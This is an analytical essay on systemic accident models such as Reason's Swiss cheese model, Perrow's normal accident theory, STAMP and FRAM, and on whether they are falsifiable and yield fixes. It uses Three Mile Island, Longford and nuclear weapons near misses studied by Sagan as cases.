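# Systemic accident models: whether they can be tested and whether they yield fixes

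## What systemic accident models claim and what their critics object to

A systemic accident model explains accidents by interactions across a whole system, including the organisation that runs it, instead of by one failed part or one mistaken act. Sociologists, psychologists and engineers have built such models since the late 1970s, largely in response to disasters in nuclear power, chemicals, shipping and spaceflight that an operator's error did little to explain. Critics object that the models fit any outcome after the fact, so nothing could refute them, and that they give investigators few concrete things to change.

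### From dominoes to Swiss cheese

Systemic accident models are meant to replace the view of an accident as a chain of events. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019), a chemical engineers' journal, most accident analyses assume that an investigator can reason backwards from effect to cause and then remedy the cause. Practitioners often call the first cause in the chain the root cause. The best-known image of the chain comes from H. W. Heinrich, whose *Industrial Accident Prevention* first appeared in 1931. He drew five dominoes in a row: social environment and ancestry, a person's fault, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, the accident, and the injury. He advised engineers to work on the domino just before the accident.

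James Reason, a British psychologist, kept the idea that accidents follow a path, but in his Swiss cheese model the path runs through a hazardous operation's layers of defence. Every layer has holes, and an accident happens only when holes in all the layers line up. Some holes are active failures, meaning slips, mistakes and violations by the people doing the work. Others are latent conditions, meaning decisions about staffing, maintenance or design that managers may have made years earlier and far from the scene. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the first version, which predates the cheese image, to a paper napkin in 1987, on which the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added the holes.

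Researchers disagree about whether this model is systemic. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has called it a reinvention of the domino model, and Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, classifies it as a model of linear chains of failure events. Larouzee and Le Coze defend its systemic foundations, as does the sociologist Andrew Hopkins. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, points out that a falling domino is sufficient to knock over the next one, whereas a failed defence is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, because the next defence normally holds. Hopkins seems right about the logic, though he concedes that real defences often depend on one another, so the failure of one can cause the rest to fail.

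### Three replacements for the chain

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He claimed that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have accidents that no management can fully prevent. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot easily see or understand. These interactions are hard to foresee because so many combinations of failures are possible. A plant with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures but about 166 million possible combinations of three. Tight coupling means there is little slack between steps, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives a dam as an example of a tightly coupled system. It describes a university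 as complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a mistaken decision. Perrow also saw a management dilemma, which SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, explains. Unexpected interactions require people on the spot who are free to act, while fast-spreading trouble requires central command, and Perrow thought no organisation could provide both.

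Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats an accident as inadequate control over a system's behaviour, which can occur even when nothing breaks. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, stress that working parts can interact unsafely, and they fault Perrow for looking only at failures. For example, a maintenance crew with a valid permit might open a drain on a pipe while a control-room operator, correctly following the day's procedure, pressurises it. A search for a broken part would find nothing. An analyst using STAMP would ask which controls should have kept the two jobs apart, who was responsible for them, and why they did not work.

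The psychologist Erik Hollnagel devised the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to trace how ordinary variation in several activities can combine into an unwanted outcome. *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) starts from the view that things go right and go wrong in much the same way. People rarely have quite the time, tools or information that the plan assumes, so they make approximate adjustments, which nearly always work. A single adjustment is seldom large enough to count as a failure, but now and then several coincide and amplify one another, which Hollnagel calls functional resonance. An analyst therefore has to describe how the work normally goes well before asking what went wrong.

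### A theory, a model and a method are different things

These ideas include theories, models and methods, though arguments about them often treat them as rivals of one kind. A theory makes predictions. Normal accident theory, for example, predicts that certain accidents will happen sooner or later, whatever managers do. A model describes an organisation, as STAMP does by representing it as a set of controls and Reason's model does by representing it as a set of defences. Such descriptions can be apt or clumsy, but they don't forecast anything. A method gives an investigator steps to follow. CAST, for instance, is the procedure for investigating a past accident with STAMP. In AcciMap, another method, which goes back to the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, the investigator draws causes on levels from physical events up to government and society.

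FRAM was first called a model, but Hollnagel (2008) renamed it a method in *From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)*. He now maintains that it has no built-in model of how systems work, and that the analyst uses it to produce one.

The distinction matters because "unfalsifiable" is a criticism of theories, and a method is a procedure, which nobody can refute. People can instead evaluate a method by its inter-analyst agreement (how far different people who apply it to the same material reach the same findings), its validity (how far its findings match what happens in the system) and whether anyone can use the results.

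Published studies have found limited agreement between analysts and poor validity. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, had 30 expert analysts apply AcciMap, CAST and a newer method, AcciNet. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three, although analysts using CAST agreed with each other significantly more than the rest. In an earlier study of the same methods, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) compared results with an expert reference analysis and judged the validity unsatisfactory. Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The two STAMP analyses shared 65% of their causal factors and the two AcciMap analyses shared 38%, but the overlap between the methods was as low as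 8%. With only two analyses per method, these percentages are weak evidence. A more serious problem is that both teams measured validity as agreement with another analysis, which is itself only an opinion about the accident.

Even if FRAM is called a method, however, it rests on claims about the world that could be refuted. For example, Hollnagel claims that variation in one activity is rarely large enough to cause an accident by itself, and a researcher could count how often it does. Reason proposed in 1988 that the more latent conditions a system contains, the more likely an accident becomes, which could also turn out to be false.

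### The charge that nothing could refute the theory

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. For example, "Every bulb in this box will burn out within 2,000 hours" is falsifiable because a bulb still lit after 2,001 hours would refute it. "Every bulb in this box will burn out eventually" is probably true, but it is unfalsifiable because a bulb that has burned for ten years may still go out tomorrow. A critic who calls a theory unfalsifiable means that no observation could count against it, which is different from calling it false.

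Critics of normal accident theory have at least four separate things in mind here, and they need separate answers.

Some critics object that the terms of normal accident theory are too vague. SINTEF lists the objection that "interactive complexity" and "tight coupling" are not defined clearly enough to make the theory testable, and Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, also calls its concepts ill-defined. Researchers have disagreed even about whether air traffic control is tightly coupled. A scale that both sides accept before they look at the accident record would meet this objection. Hopkins adds that the theory appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint about vagueness, because a claim can be shown to be wrong only if it rules something out. Presumably some parts of the theory are testable and others are not.

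Another difficulty is deciding where the system ends. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, argue that an analyst can define a system so that a normal accident did occur in it, or so that none did. One example is the explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, in September 1998. A heat exchanger became so cold that it turned brittle, and when operators restarted the flow of warm oil, it fractured and released gas, which ignited and killed two men. If the system is that one plant, the cause looks like a hazard that a standard engineering review would have caught. But the site's three plants were interconnected, Esso had not identified the danger in that, and the state of Victoria lost its gas supply for two weeks. If the system is the state's whole gas system, the explosion looks much more like a normal accident in Perrow's sense. An analyst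 can answer this objection only by fixing the boundary before classifying the accident.

Perrow also gives no date by which an accident must happen. By "normal" he means inevitable, not frequent, as Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains, and Silvast and Kelman observe that no record of safe operation rules out a future accident. A predicted rate could be tested. Suppose Perrow had claimed that such plants average one major accident per 1,000 years of operation. If the plants then ran for a combined 5,000 years without one, the probability of that record under his claim would be e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, and few people would still believe the claim.

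The objection that applies most widely beyond Perrow's theory is that analysts build their explanations only after they know the outcome. In November 2004, gas from a damaged well came up through the sea beneath Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform with 261 people aboard. The people who planned the work on the well had not thought it especially complex or dangerous. Afterward, SINTEF's researchers found complex interactions everywhere. For example, the crew had only vague symptoms to go on, and a ship bringing the drilling mud they needed might have ignited the gas. The researchers concluded that a system of apparently moderate complexity can become far more complex as an accident unfolds. This may well be true, but if analysts may raise a system's complexity rating because it had an accident, no accident in a simple system can ever count against the theory. FRAM gives analysts even more freedom.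 According to *Retrospective Analysis*, a page on the method's official site, they may include variability that could have existed under other conditions as well as variability that did exist. Root-cause analysis is no less open to this objection, since anyone can assemble a chain of events once they know the outcome.

Silvast and Kelman accept that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable, but they still want engineers to learn it because, they argue, society keeps building as though it were untrue. This is reasonable advice about humility, but it is less useful to someone choosing between two designs. That person needs the comparative claim that more complexity and tighter coupling bring more accidents of this kind. This claim can be falsified if someone can measure both properties.

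### Why every accident has indefinitely many causes

A but-for cause is a condition without which the accident would not have happened. Any accident has an unlimited number of them. Hopkins remarks that an injury would not have occurred if the worker had stayed at home that day, but nobody learns anything from that. Identifying a but-for cause also requires guessing what would have happened without it, so the conclusion is only probable.

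In *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, Hopkins (2003) draws a network of causes for the Longford accident that ranges from a valve to the world economy. In his network, competition pushed Esso to cut costs, and the cuts removed engineers from the site, lengthened the maintenance backlog and postponed the hazard review of the plant that exploded. The parties at the public inquiry chose the causes that suited their purposes. Esso blamed its operators, and the lawyers for its workforce blamed Esso. The state's labour council, which could influence the government but not the company, emphasised weak regulation. The commissioners had to decide whether Esso had broken the law, and they named inadequate training and procedures as the "real causes".

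An investigator who looks for organisational causes will find some, and the deeper the investigation goes, the more it will find, as Larouzee and Le Coze note in their account of Reason. Finding them is therefore poor evidence that organisational causes matter more than others. Better evidence would come from a comparison with similar plants that had the same cost-cutting and backlog but did not explode.

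Hopkins argues that breaking any one link would probably have averted the Longford explosion, so complexity is what makes accidents so preventable, and Perrow has it backwards. This reasoning works for the accident that happened but settles little about the next one, which may come about through another of those 166 million combinations. Hopkins himself later wrote in *Issues in safety science* that an inquiry's causal analysis of one accident does not lead directly to recommendations, which need argument or evidence from beyond the case.

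### The charge that the models yield no fixes

A finding is actionable if it specifies a change, someone who can make it, and a way to tell whether the change worked. Systemic findings can fail to meet this standard in different ways.

The change a model recommends may be too large for anyone to adopt. Perrow advised abandoning potentially catastrophic systems that nobody can simplify, loosen or organise suitably, among which he included large nuclear power stations and strategic nuclear weapons. His advice is definite, but critics call it fatalistic or politically unacceptable. Dulac and colleagues reply that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds back-up parts and therefore complexity. Redundancy can backfire, as it did at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, when a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off, stopped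 the flow of coolant and led to a partial meltdown. Other remedies make a system simpler, such as replacing a hazardous material or separating processes that don't need to be connected. Shipbuilders can also provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that loosening a system can sacrifice efficiency or extra functions, which are usually why designers choose tight coupling.

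A finding can also be so general that nobody takes responsibility for it. Market forces were a but-for cause of the Longford explosion, yet no party at the inquiry mentioned them, since none stood to gain by it. Hopkins drew from them a remedy that a government could act on, which was regulation strong enough to override the pressure to cut costs. The choice of method may affect how general the recommendations are. In the Sewol comparison, Filho and colleagues found that the AcciMap analyses tended to produce recommendations about the system as a whole, while the STAMP analyses produced a wider range across several levels.

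Systemic methods may also take too much training and effort to use. Hollnagel warns against using FRAM without a grounding in its theory and recommends a course or an experienced guide, but admits that courses are far from regular. Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systemic accident analysis*, interviewed 42 safety experts from ten countries about what hinders the use of systemic methods, and urged researchers to make the methods fit practitioners' needs. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Study on developments in accident investigation methods* (2008) presents FRAM and STAMP as suitable tools for nuclear power, a tightly coupled industry that is hard to understand in full. However, most of the incidents the industry investigates are less tightly coupled and easier to understand, so simpler methods suit them.

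Whether systemic models can be tested and whether they yield fixes cannot be settled for such models in general, because the answers differ between models and between accidents. The questions become definite when asked about a particular accident: what the model ruled out, whether anyone committed to that before knowing the result, what changes the model pointed to, and whether the people expected to make those changes could do so.

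## The dispute over whether Three Mile Island was a normal accident

Perrow developed normal accident theory from studying one event, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Hopkins later argued that this was not a normal accident, and if he is right, the theory no longer has its best example.

### What the operators saw

The reactor heated water under high pressure, which passed its heat to a separate circuit where steam drove the turbine. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the reactor was at 97% power when the first pump feeding the steam circuit stopped, 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m. The safety system shut down the turbine within two seconds. The probable trigger was about a cupful of water that leaked through a seal and produced a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but no water got through because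 maintenance workers had left the valves in their lines closed two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators, who took eight minutes to discover that the valves were closed.

Because the steam circuit was no longer removing heat, pressure rose in the reactor's own circuit. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, but the light showed only the command sent to the valve, not its position. Engineers had added this light after the valve failed once before. About 32,000 gallons of water, a third of the coolant, escaped in 140 minutes.

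No gauge measured the water level in the core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds water in its lower half and steam in its upper half. The steam cushions shocks in the pipes. The relief valve was at the top of this tank, so water moved up towards the opening, and the tank filled while the core was losing water. The operators had learned to avoid a full pressurizer, because a shock with no steam to absorb it could break pipes. They therefore followed standard procedure and cut back high-pressure injection, the emergency system that was pumping cold water into the core. With the relief valve open, this left the core without enough water.

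Other clues were hard to read. The relief valve had been leaking for weeks, which made temperature readings from its drain pipe unreliable. So many alarms sounded that the operators had to turn some off, and the computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind. After about two hours, a newcomer to the control room noticed the leak that the others had missed, and the staff stopped it by closing a second valve. By then more than half of the core had melted or was about to. Just under ten hours into the accident, hydrogen ignited in the containment building and produced about half the pressure the building was designed to withstand.

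### From one accident to all such accidents

Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, blamed the operators. The President's Commission faulted their training and the equipment as well, but concluded that their actions turned "what should have been a minor incident" into the accident. According to BTW Media, the Commission also found that the operators had performed above the national average in the licensing process.

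Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, rejected the charge of operator error. Cutting back the injection became an error, he argued, only once people knew that the valve was open. Staff could have dealt with any of the failures separately, but the failures interacted in a way that nobody in the control room understood. His general argument, which he developed in *Normal Accidents* in 1984, has five premises:

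1. Anything in a plant can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings.
2. In a complex plant, small failures can combine in more ways than designers can foresee or trainers can rehearse.
3. Operators who meet an unforeseen combination will take it for something familiar and act accordingly.
4. Tight coupling lets the damage spread before they can correct themselves.
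5. Extra safety devices bring extra parts and connections, so they cannot remove the problem.

Perrow concludes that accidents of this kind are bound to happen at some plant at some time. In one sense this is true of any accident with a constant chance above zero, even one caused by a single broken bolt, because it will almost certainly happen eventually. Suppose the chance of a normal accident is one in 10,000 per reactor per year. If 400 reactors run for 25 years, the chance of at least one is 63%. If better management cuts the annual risk to a tenth, the chance over the same period falls to just under 10%. The important question is therefore how far management can reduce the risk. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow grants that quality control and training make system accidents (his other name for normal accidents) less frequent, although he thinks they can never be sufficient.

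Perrow once made a numerical forecast. In 1981 he counted at least sixteen earlier serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants and expected about sixteen more in the next 400 reactor-years, which he equated with five calendar years. The forecast is falsifiable, because if his rate were right, the chance of seeing five or fewer in that period would be about 0.1%. But he did not define a near accident or say how many of the sixteen were normal accidents, so sympathetic and hostile observers could easily reach different counts.

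### Hopkins's explanation and the warnings

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, attributes the accident to management failures, particularly in communicating information. He argues that such explanations fit a wide variety of disasters, whereas Perrow's fits few. He also argues that Perrow's theory reflects a wish to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that blaming management does this equally well.

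The best evidence for his account comes from Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, the pressurizer filled, and the operators cut back the injection. The reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity, and they discovered the open valve before the core was damaged. Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer to investigate, and he proposed warning every plant with the same equipment not to cut back the injection too soon. The proposal went to the customer service department, where it sat for months. When an engineer finally asked the responsible manager about it at the water cooler, the manager said something like "no problem" and hurried off to a meeting, leaving the engineer unsure which problem he meant. The company sent the warning only after Three Mile Island.

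An engineer named Michelson also gave a warning. He worked at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that was thinking of buying a similar reactor, and his report described how the pressurizer could fill while the core lost water, and how operators might respond by cutting back the injection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received the report in November 1977, understood it and told nobody. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later that it had already considered these matters. The President's Commission found a serious lack of communication within and among the companies, and a similar problem at the regulator.

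Perrow knew all this, and most of these details come from his 1981 article. He thought the manager had given the memo a reasonable priority by the standards of the time. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and nobody had a workable system for analysing them. Even operators who remembered the memo would first have had to recognise what kind of leak they were facing. Perrow adds that the new instructions proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them several months later, and that a revision made them similar to the old ones again.

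This makes it harder to believe that sending one memo would have solved the problem. But Perrow goes too far when he claims that the warnings of a normal accident can be understood only in hindsight. Michelson and the Babcock & Wilcox engineer both recognised in writing, before the accident, that cutting back the injection was dangerous.

### Which facts could settle it

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In his book, Perrow defines a system accident as an unanticipated interaction of multiple failures. Michelson had anticipated the interaction that occurred at Three Mile Island, but the operators had not, so whether the accident meets the definition depends on whose foresight counts. It also depends on where the system ends, which Silvast and Kelman say an analyst can choose. Perrow described the plant as tightly coupled internally but only loosely coupled to the rest of the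 industry. The accident therefore looks like a normal accident if the system is the plant, but like a failure to pass on a message if the system is the industry.

Researchers could gather evidence on whether anyone could have prevented the accident. They could give some crews the Davis-Besse warning, mixed in with a year's worth of routine notices, and present warned and unwarned crews with the readings from 28 March in a simulator. Hopkins's explanation would be much stronger if the warned crews kept the injection running, and Perrow's would be much stronger if they did no better than the unwarned crews. Researchers could also search the company's files for equally alarming memos about problems that never occurred. If there were only a few, ignoring the Davis-Besse warning would look like bad management, but if there were hundreds, Perrow would have a good defence of the manager.

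Comparisons with similar plants that had no accident would also help, but Perrow complains in a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, that nobody makes them. Both explanations need such comparisons. By Perrow's count, the relief valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants, so a stuck valve was clearly not enough to cause a meltdown. Poor communication was presumably common across the industry as well. Perrow also describes an accident at the Dresden 2 reactor near Chicago, whose owner ranked as one of the two best-managed utilities in the country. Operators overfilled the reactor because an indicator had stuck, and further failures raised the containment pressure to 2.4 atmospheres, against a design limit of 5.1. The accident suggests that good management does not eliminate such accidents, but one case cannot show how much rarer good management makes them.

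Perrow's own standard weakens his case that Three Mile Island was a normal accident. He writes that in the quintessential system accident, nobody did anything seriously wrong. Yet his 1981 article lists equipment that stayed broken for weeks, a damaged tank that operators were bypassing, and auxiliary pumps out of service in violation of federal regulations. He considered this fairly normal for complex plants, and noted that ammonia plants averaged a fire every eleven months. But he later conceded that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Hopkins therefore has the better explanation of this accident. Because Three Mile Island was not a well-run plant, it is poor evidence on whether a well-run plant would eventually have such an accident too.

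### Hopkins's wider objections

Two years earlier, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins had made five objections to the theory as a whole. One was that it applies to only a very small category of accidents. Perrow largely agrees. In the 1984 book he estimated that American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year, that about 10% of these described accidents, and that perhaps 5% to 10% of those were system accidents. That comes to 15 to 30 system accidents a year, and none was known to have harmed anyone outside the plants.

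Perrow holds that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not truly system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. A reviewer of his new edition nonetheless wrote in *Technology Review* in March 2000 that all four had borne out his warnings perfectly. Perrow studies system accidents, though they are rare, because they would remain even if managers prevented every accident they could. That is a good reason to study them, but the accidents that have killed thousands were preventable.

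Perrow's 1981 article lends some support to the complaint that the theory's concepts are ill-defined, since it treats "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as two names for one property. His book separates them and lists the signs of each. Signs of interactive complexity include crowded equipment, feedback loops and indirect information, while signs of tight coupling include processes that cannot wait and steps with a fixed order. Perrow also stresses that simple interactions predominate in every system, so complexity is a matter of degree. These lists help, but they include no rule for weighing one sign against another. Perrow admitted that his reasoning might be circular, and Leveson has criticised his classification of industries. Perrow later welcomed an attempt to measure both properties in petrochemical plants.

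Hopkins also argues that the theory is wrong in some crucial respects. An apparent example came after his paper, with the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. According to the publisher of Perrow's 1999 edition, Perrow considered this the "quintessential 'Normal Accident'" of the time. Many systems did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow credited much of this to repairs made in advance. He also acknowledged that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, and concluded that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems such as a nuclear plant or an aircraft. The concession was honest, but Perrow lowered his rating of the coupling after he knew the result, so the result could not count against the claim that tight coupling brings accidents.

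The theory also changed in other ways, though Hopkins objects that attempts to expand it replace it instead. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied near misses with American nuclear weapons, emphasised that organisations make decisions amid confusion and that groups within them pursue their own interests. Perrow replies that his book briefly mentioned both ideas and that he should have stressed them more. Le Coze, in *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, also finds a second, less obvious message in the book, besides the technological determinism that critics attack.

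Sagan's additions seem compatible with the original theory. They explain why small failures are common and why organisations don't learn from them, without changing the account of how failures interact. A further addition is harder to defend. In the 1999 edition, Perrow endorses an analysis by Scott Snook of the US Military Academy, who studied how two American fighter jets shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq. Snook called it a normal accident without any failures, only small departures from procedure that were sensible in themselves. But Perrow had defined a system accident as an interaction of multiple failures, so Hopkins's objection is right about this case.

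### Abandon, restrict or improve

Hopkins also objects that the theory has very limited policy relevance. Perrow's book does end with policy advice, which depends on how catastrophic a technology's accidents could be and how much its alternatives would cost.

| Perrow's advice | Where it applies | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High potential for catastrophe, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
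| Restrict | Somewhat less potential, costlier but still affordable alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low risk, expensive alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, road safety |

Perrow's measure of catastrophic potential includes both system accidents and component failure accidents, in which parts fail in an expected sequence. His advice to abandon nuclear power therefore doesn't depend on whether Three Mile Island was a normal accident. Someone who accepts Hopkins's explanation could still want to close nuclear plants if they expect managers to keep failing.

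The recommendation to close nuclear plants is mostly actionable, because it specifies a change that governments can make. In 1981 Perrow argued that the United States could do without its nuclear plants, because they produced about 12% of its electricity and other plants had more than twice that much spare capacity. It is less clear how to judge whether closure had worked, because a closed reactor cannot melt down but whatever replaces it may do other harm. Perrow's analysis excludes the routine pollution from burning fossil fuels because it is not an accident, which is a serious omission when the decision is whether to close reactors.

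Events also cast doubt on Perrow's sorting of technologies almost immediately. His book, published in 1984, put chemical plants in the mildest category. That December, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Perrow later explained that such catastrophes are rare because a large release has to coincide with the wrong wind and with people living nearby who have no warning. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had Bhopal's catastrophic potential but lacked the other conditions. Chemical plants could therefore have a reassuring record and still have the potential for catastrophe that Perrow's sorting was meant to capture.

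His later advice, in the encyclopedia entry, includes smaller steps such as making owners pay the full costs of accidents, reducing the size of operations, moving them away from cities and decoupling their parts. For instance, he sees no engineering need for pools of spent fuel to sit on top of nuclear plants. An owner or a regulator could carry out any of these steps. Babcock & Wilcox made a comparable change after Three Mile Island, when it made its reactors shut down whenever the turbine did, so that they depended less on the relief valve. The change cost money because the old design had reduced expensive downtime by letting a reactor keep running without its turbine.

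Hopkins's own study of the Longford explosion offers some support for decoupling. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) recounts that the fire at the gas plant could not go out until workers had isolated the plant from two neighbouring plants, which kept feeding the fire through pipe connections that people on the site understood poorly.

Managerial remedies can be unwelcome too. In *Three Mile Island and Bhopal*, Ahearne recalls from his time at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that utilities were generally unwilling to raise operator qualifications significantly. Better-qualified operators would have needed higher salaries, and the companies disliked the idea of paying them more than many managers earned.

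Perrow continued to recommend abandonment after the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) accepts that governments and businesses can always do more through regulation, design and training, but maintains that some systems are too dangerous to exist. In another article that year, he argued that private firms have the incentive, and often the power, to resist effective regulation. If so, the milder remedies may be no easier to impose than closure. Most of his advice is actionable but unwelcome, because particular people would have to give up output, profit or weapons to follow it. The harder problem for a government is deciding which category a technology belongs in, and Bhopal suggests that Perrow misclassified at least one.

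## Nuclear weapons, aircraft carriers and what a safe record proves

Three Mile Island was too poorly run to show whether a well-run organisation would have such an accident anyway. American nuclear weapons are a better test, because few people have stronger reasons to avoid an accident than those who look after them. None of the weapons has ever detonated at full scale by accident. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified records to compare normal accident theory with the more optimistic views of researchers who study high reliability organisations. These organisations run a hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, which the researchers credit to how the organisations are run.

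### The evidence from carriers and air traffic control

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley noticed that some hazardous organisations were doing far better than expected. According to Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (2011), they began with the American air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Californian utility PG&E, and peacetime flying from two Navy aircraft carriers. They later added PG&E's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. Perrow and Sagan worked from documents, many written after something had gone wrong. The Berkeley group relied more on watching normal operations and interviewing the people who carried them out.

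An aircraft carrier looks like a place where Perrow would expect accidents. Crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck, close to fuel and weapons, and a jet coming in to land cannot wait while someone consults an officer. In their 1991 article *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, La Porte and Paula Consolini described how staff on carriers and in air traffic control centres follow rank and written procedure when things are quiet, but when the pace rises, whoever has the most relevant skill makes the decisions.

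This is meant to solve Perrow's management dilemma, in which an organisation needs central command and local freedom at once. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, explains that senior people set the premises for everyone's decisions in advance, so that junior people can then act on the spot. For example, an officer might rule that nobody lands while there is debris on the deck, and any sailor who sees debris could then stop the landings.

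Members of the school also trust redundancy more than Perrow does. They expect a second component, or a second pair of eyes, to catch what the first one misses. His concern is that back-ups can share a weakness. Haavik's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose booster rocket had a second O-ring to back up the first. Both rings were sensitive to the weather, and both failed during the launch.

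The main weakness of the Berkeley evidence is how the group chose its cases. According to Bourrier, the researchers decided beforehand which organisations were highly reliable and never intended to take a large sample. Suppose 100 organisations each have a 5% chance of a serious accident every year, whatever their managers do. After 20 years, about 36 will still have clean records. A researcher who visits three of the 36 may well find conscientious staff and frequent drills, and could easily credit them for a clean record that was only luck. To find out whether the drills matter, the researcher would also have to visit some of the other 64. Later researchers have also argued that carriers and air traffic control are loosely coupled, in which case Perrow would expect them to be fairly safe.

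The Berkeley researchers did not claim to have a recipe for reliability. One of them, Gene Rochlin, wrote that their work was not meant to make things work better, and he worried that the label "high reliability" would mislead people. Bourrier observes that it has since become a marketing term, which hospitals and companies now want applied to them. The school's best-known fixes are therefore largely other people's adaptations of its observations.

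### Sagan's test

Sagan drew opposing predictions from the two schools. According to his summary, which the blog post *High reliability organizations* quotes, the optimists accept that people aren't perfectly rational but believe that a well-designed organisation can compensate for human weaknesses.

| Question | High reliability school | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Can good management prevent serious accidents? | Yes, if leaders put safety first | No, although such accidents will be rare |
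| Do back-ups make a system safer? | Yes, if they are independent | They may do more harm than good |
| Can an organisation combine central and local control? | Yes, through training and a shared culture | Not for long |
| Do organisations learn from accidents and near misses? | Yes, and from simulations too | Often not, because groups protect their own interests |

Nobody can confirm the prediction that an accident will eventually happen without waiting for one. The predictions about back-ups, control and learning are easier to check because they concern things that happen every year. Robertson's review of Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*, published under the same title, lists the episodes Sagan used to test them. They include the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the early warning system that watched for a Soviet attack, and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland. Sagan used a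 nuclear alert in 1973 to check whether the military had learned from earlier mistakes.

Sagan regarded the nuclear forces as a tough test for normal accident theory. Avoiding an accident was a top political priority, and the staff were disciplined, intensively trained and isolated from civilian life. If disaster nearly struck even there, the optimists could hardly blame poor management. According to course slides from UNESP, a Brazilian university, Sagan began by believing that the chance of a serious nuclear accident was remote and ended up more pessimistic than Perrow. One of his reasons was that strict discipline also has harmful effects.

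### Two near misses in October 1962

Around midnight on 25 October, at the height of the missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The base raised a sabotage alarm, which put other bases on alert. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a klaxon announced a Soviet attack because, as Sagan recalls in Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, a wiring mistake had set off the wrong signal. The pilots started their engines. According to NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, their planes were carrying live nuclear weapons. A commander called Duluth, discovered the mistake, and stopped the aircraft by driving onto the runway.

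Three days later the staff of an American radar station mistook a satellite for a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. Someone had just loaded a test tape that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation seemed to confirm the sighting. The staff reported an attack to commanders in Colorado, and people realised the mistake only after no explosion came.

The radar incident is closer to what Perrow had in mind, because the satellite and the tape were each harmless and nobody had foreseen how they would look together. The wiring at Volk Field was more like an ordinary fault, since a test of the alarm would presumably have revealed it.

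Sagan concluded that such episodes are strong evidence against the high reliability school. He attributed the avoidance of war less to safeguards the military had designed than to individual common sense, luck, and people outside the organisation, such as Soviet pilots who held their fire. Perrow, whose own theory competes with the high reliability school's, agrees that the school's theory did poorly in Sagan's tests.

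### Why each side could claim the same record

Someone who admires high reliability organisations could tell the Volk Field story as a success. An officer close to the problem doubted the alarm, checked it, and had the authority to stop the planes, which is what local control is for. Sagan can reply that the alarm system failed and that everything then depended on one person thinking to make a call. The two sides agree on the facts but disagree about whether that person's good sense was part of the system, which is an example of the boundary problem that Silvast and Kelman describe.

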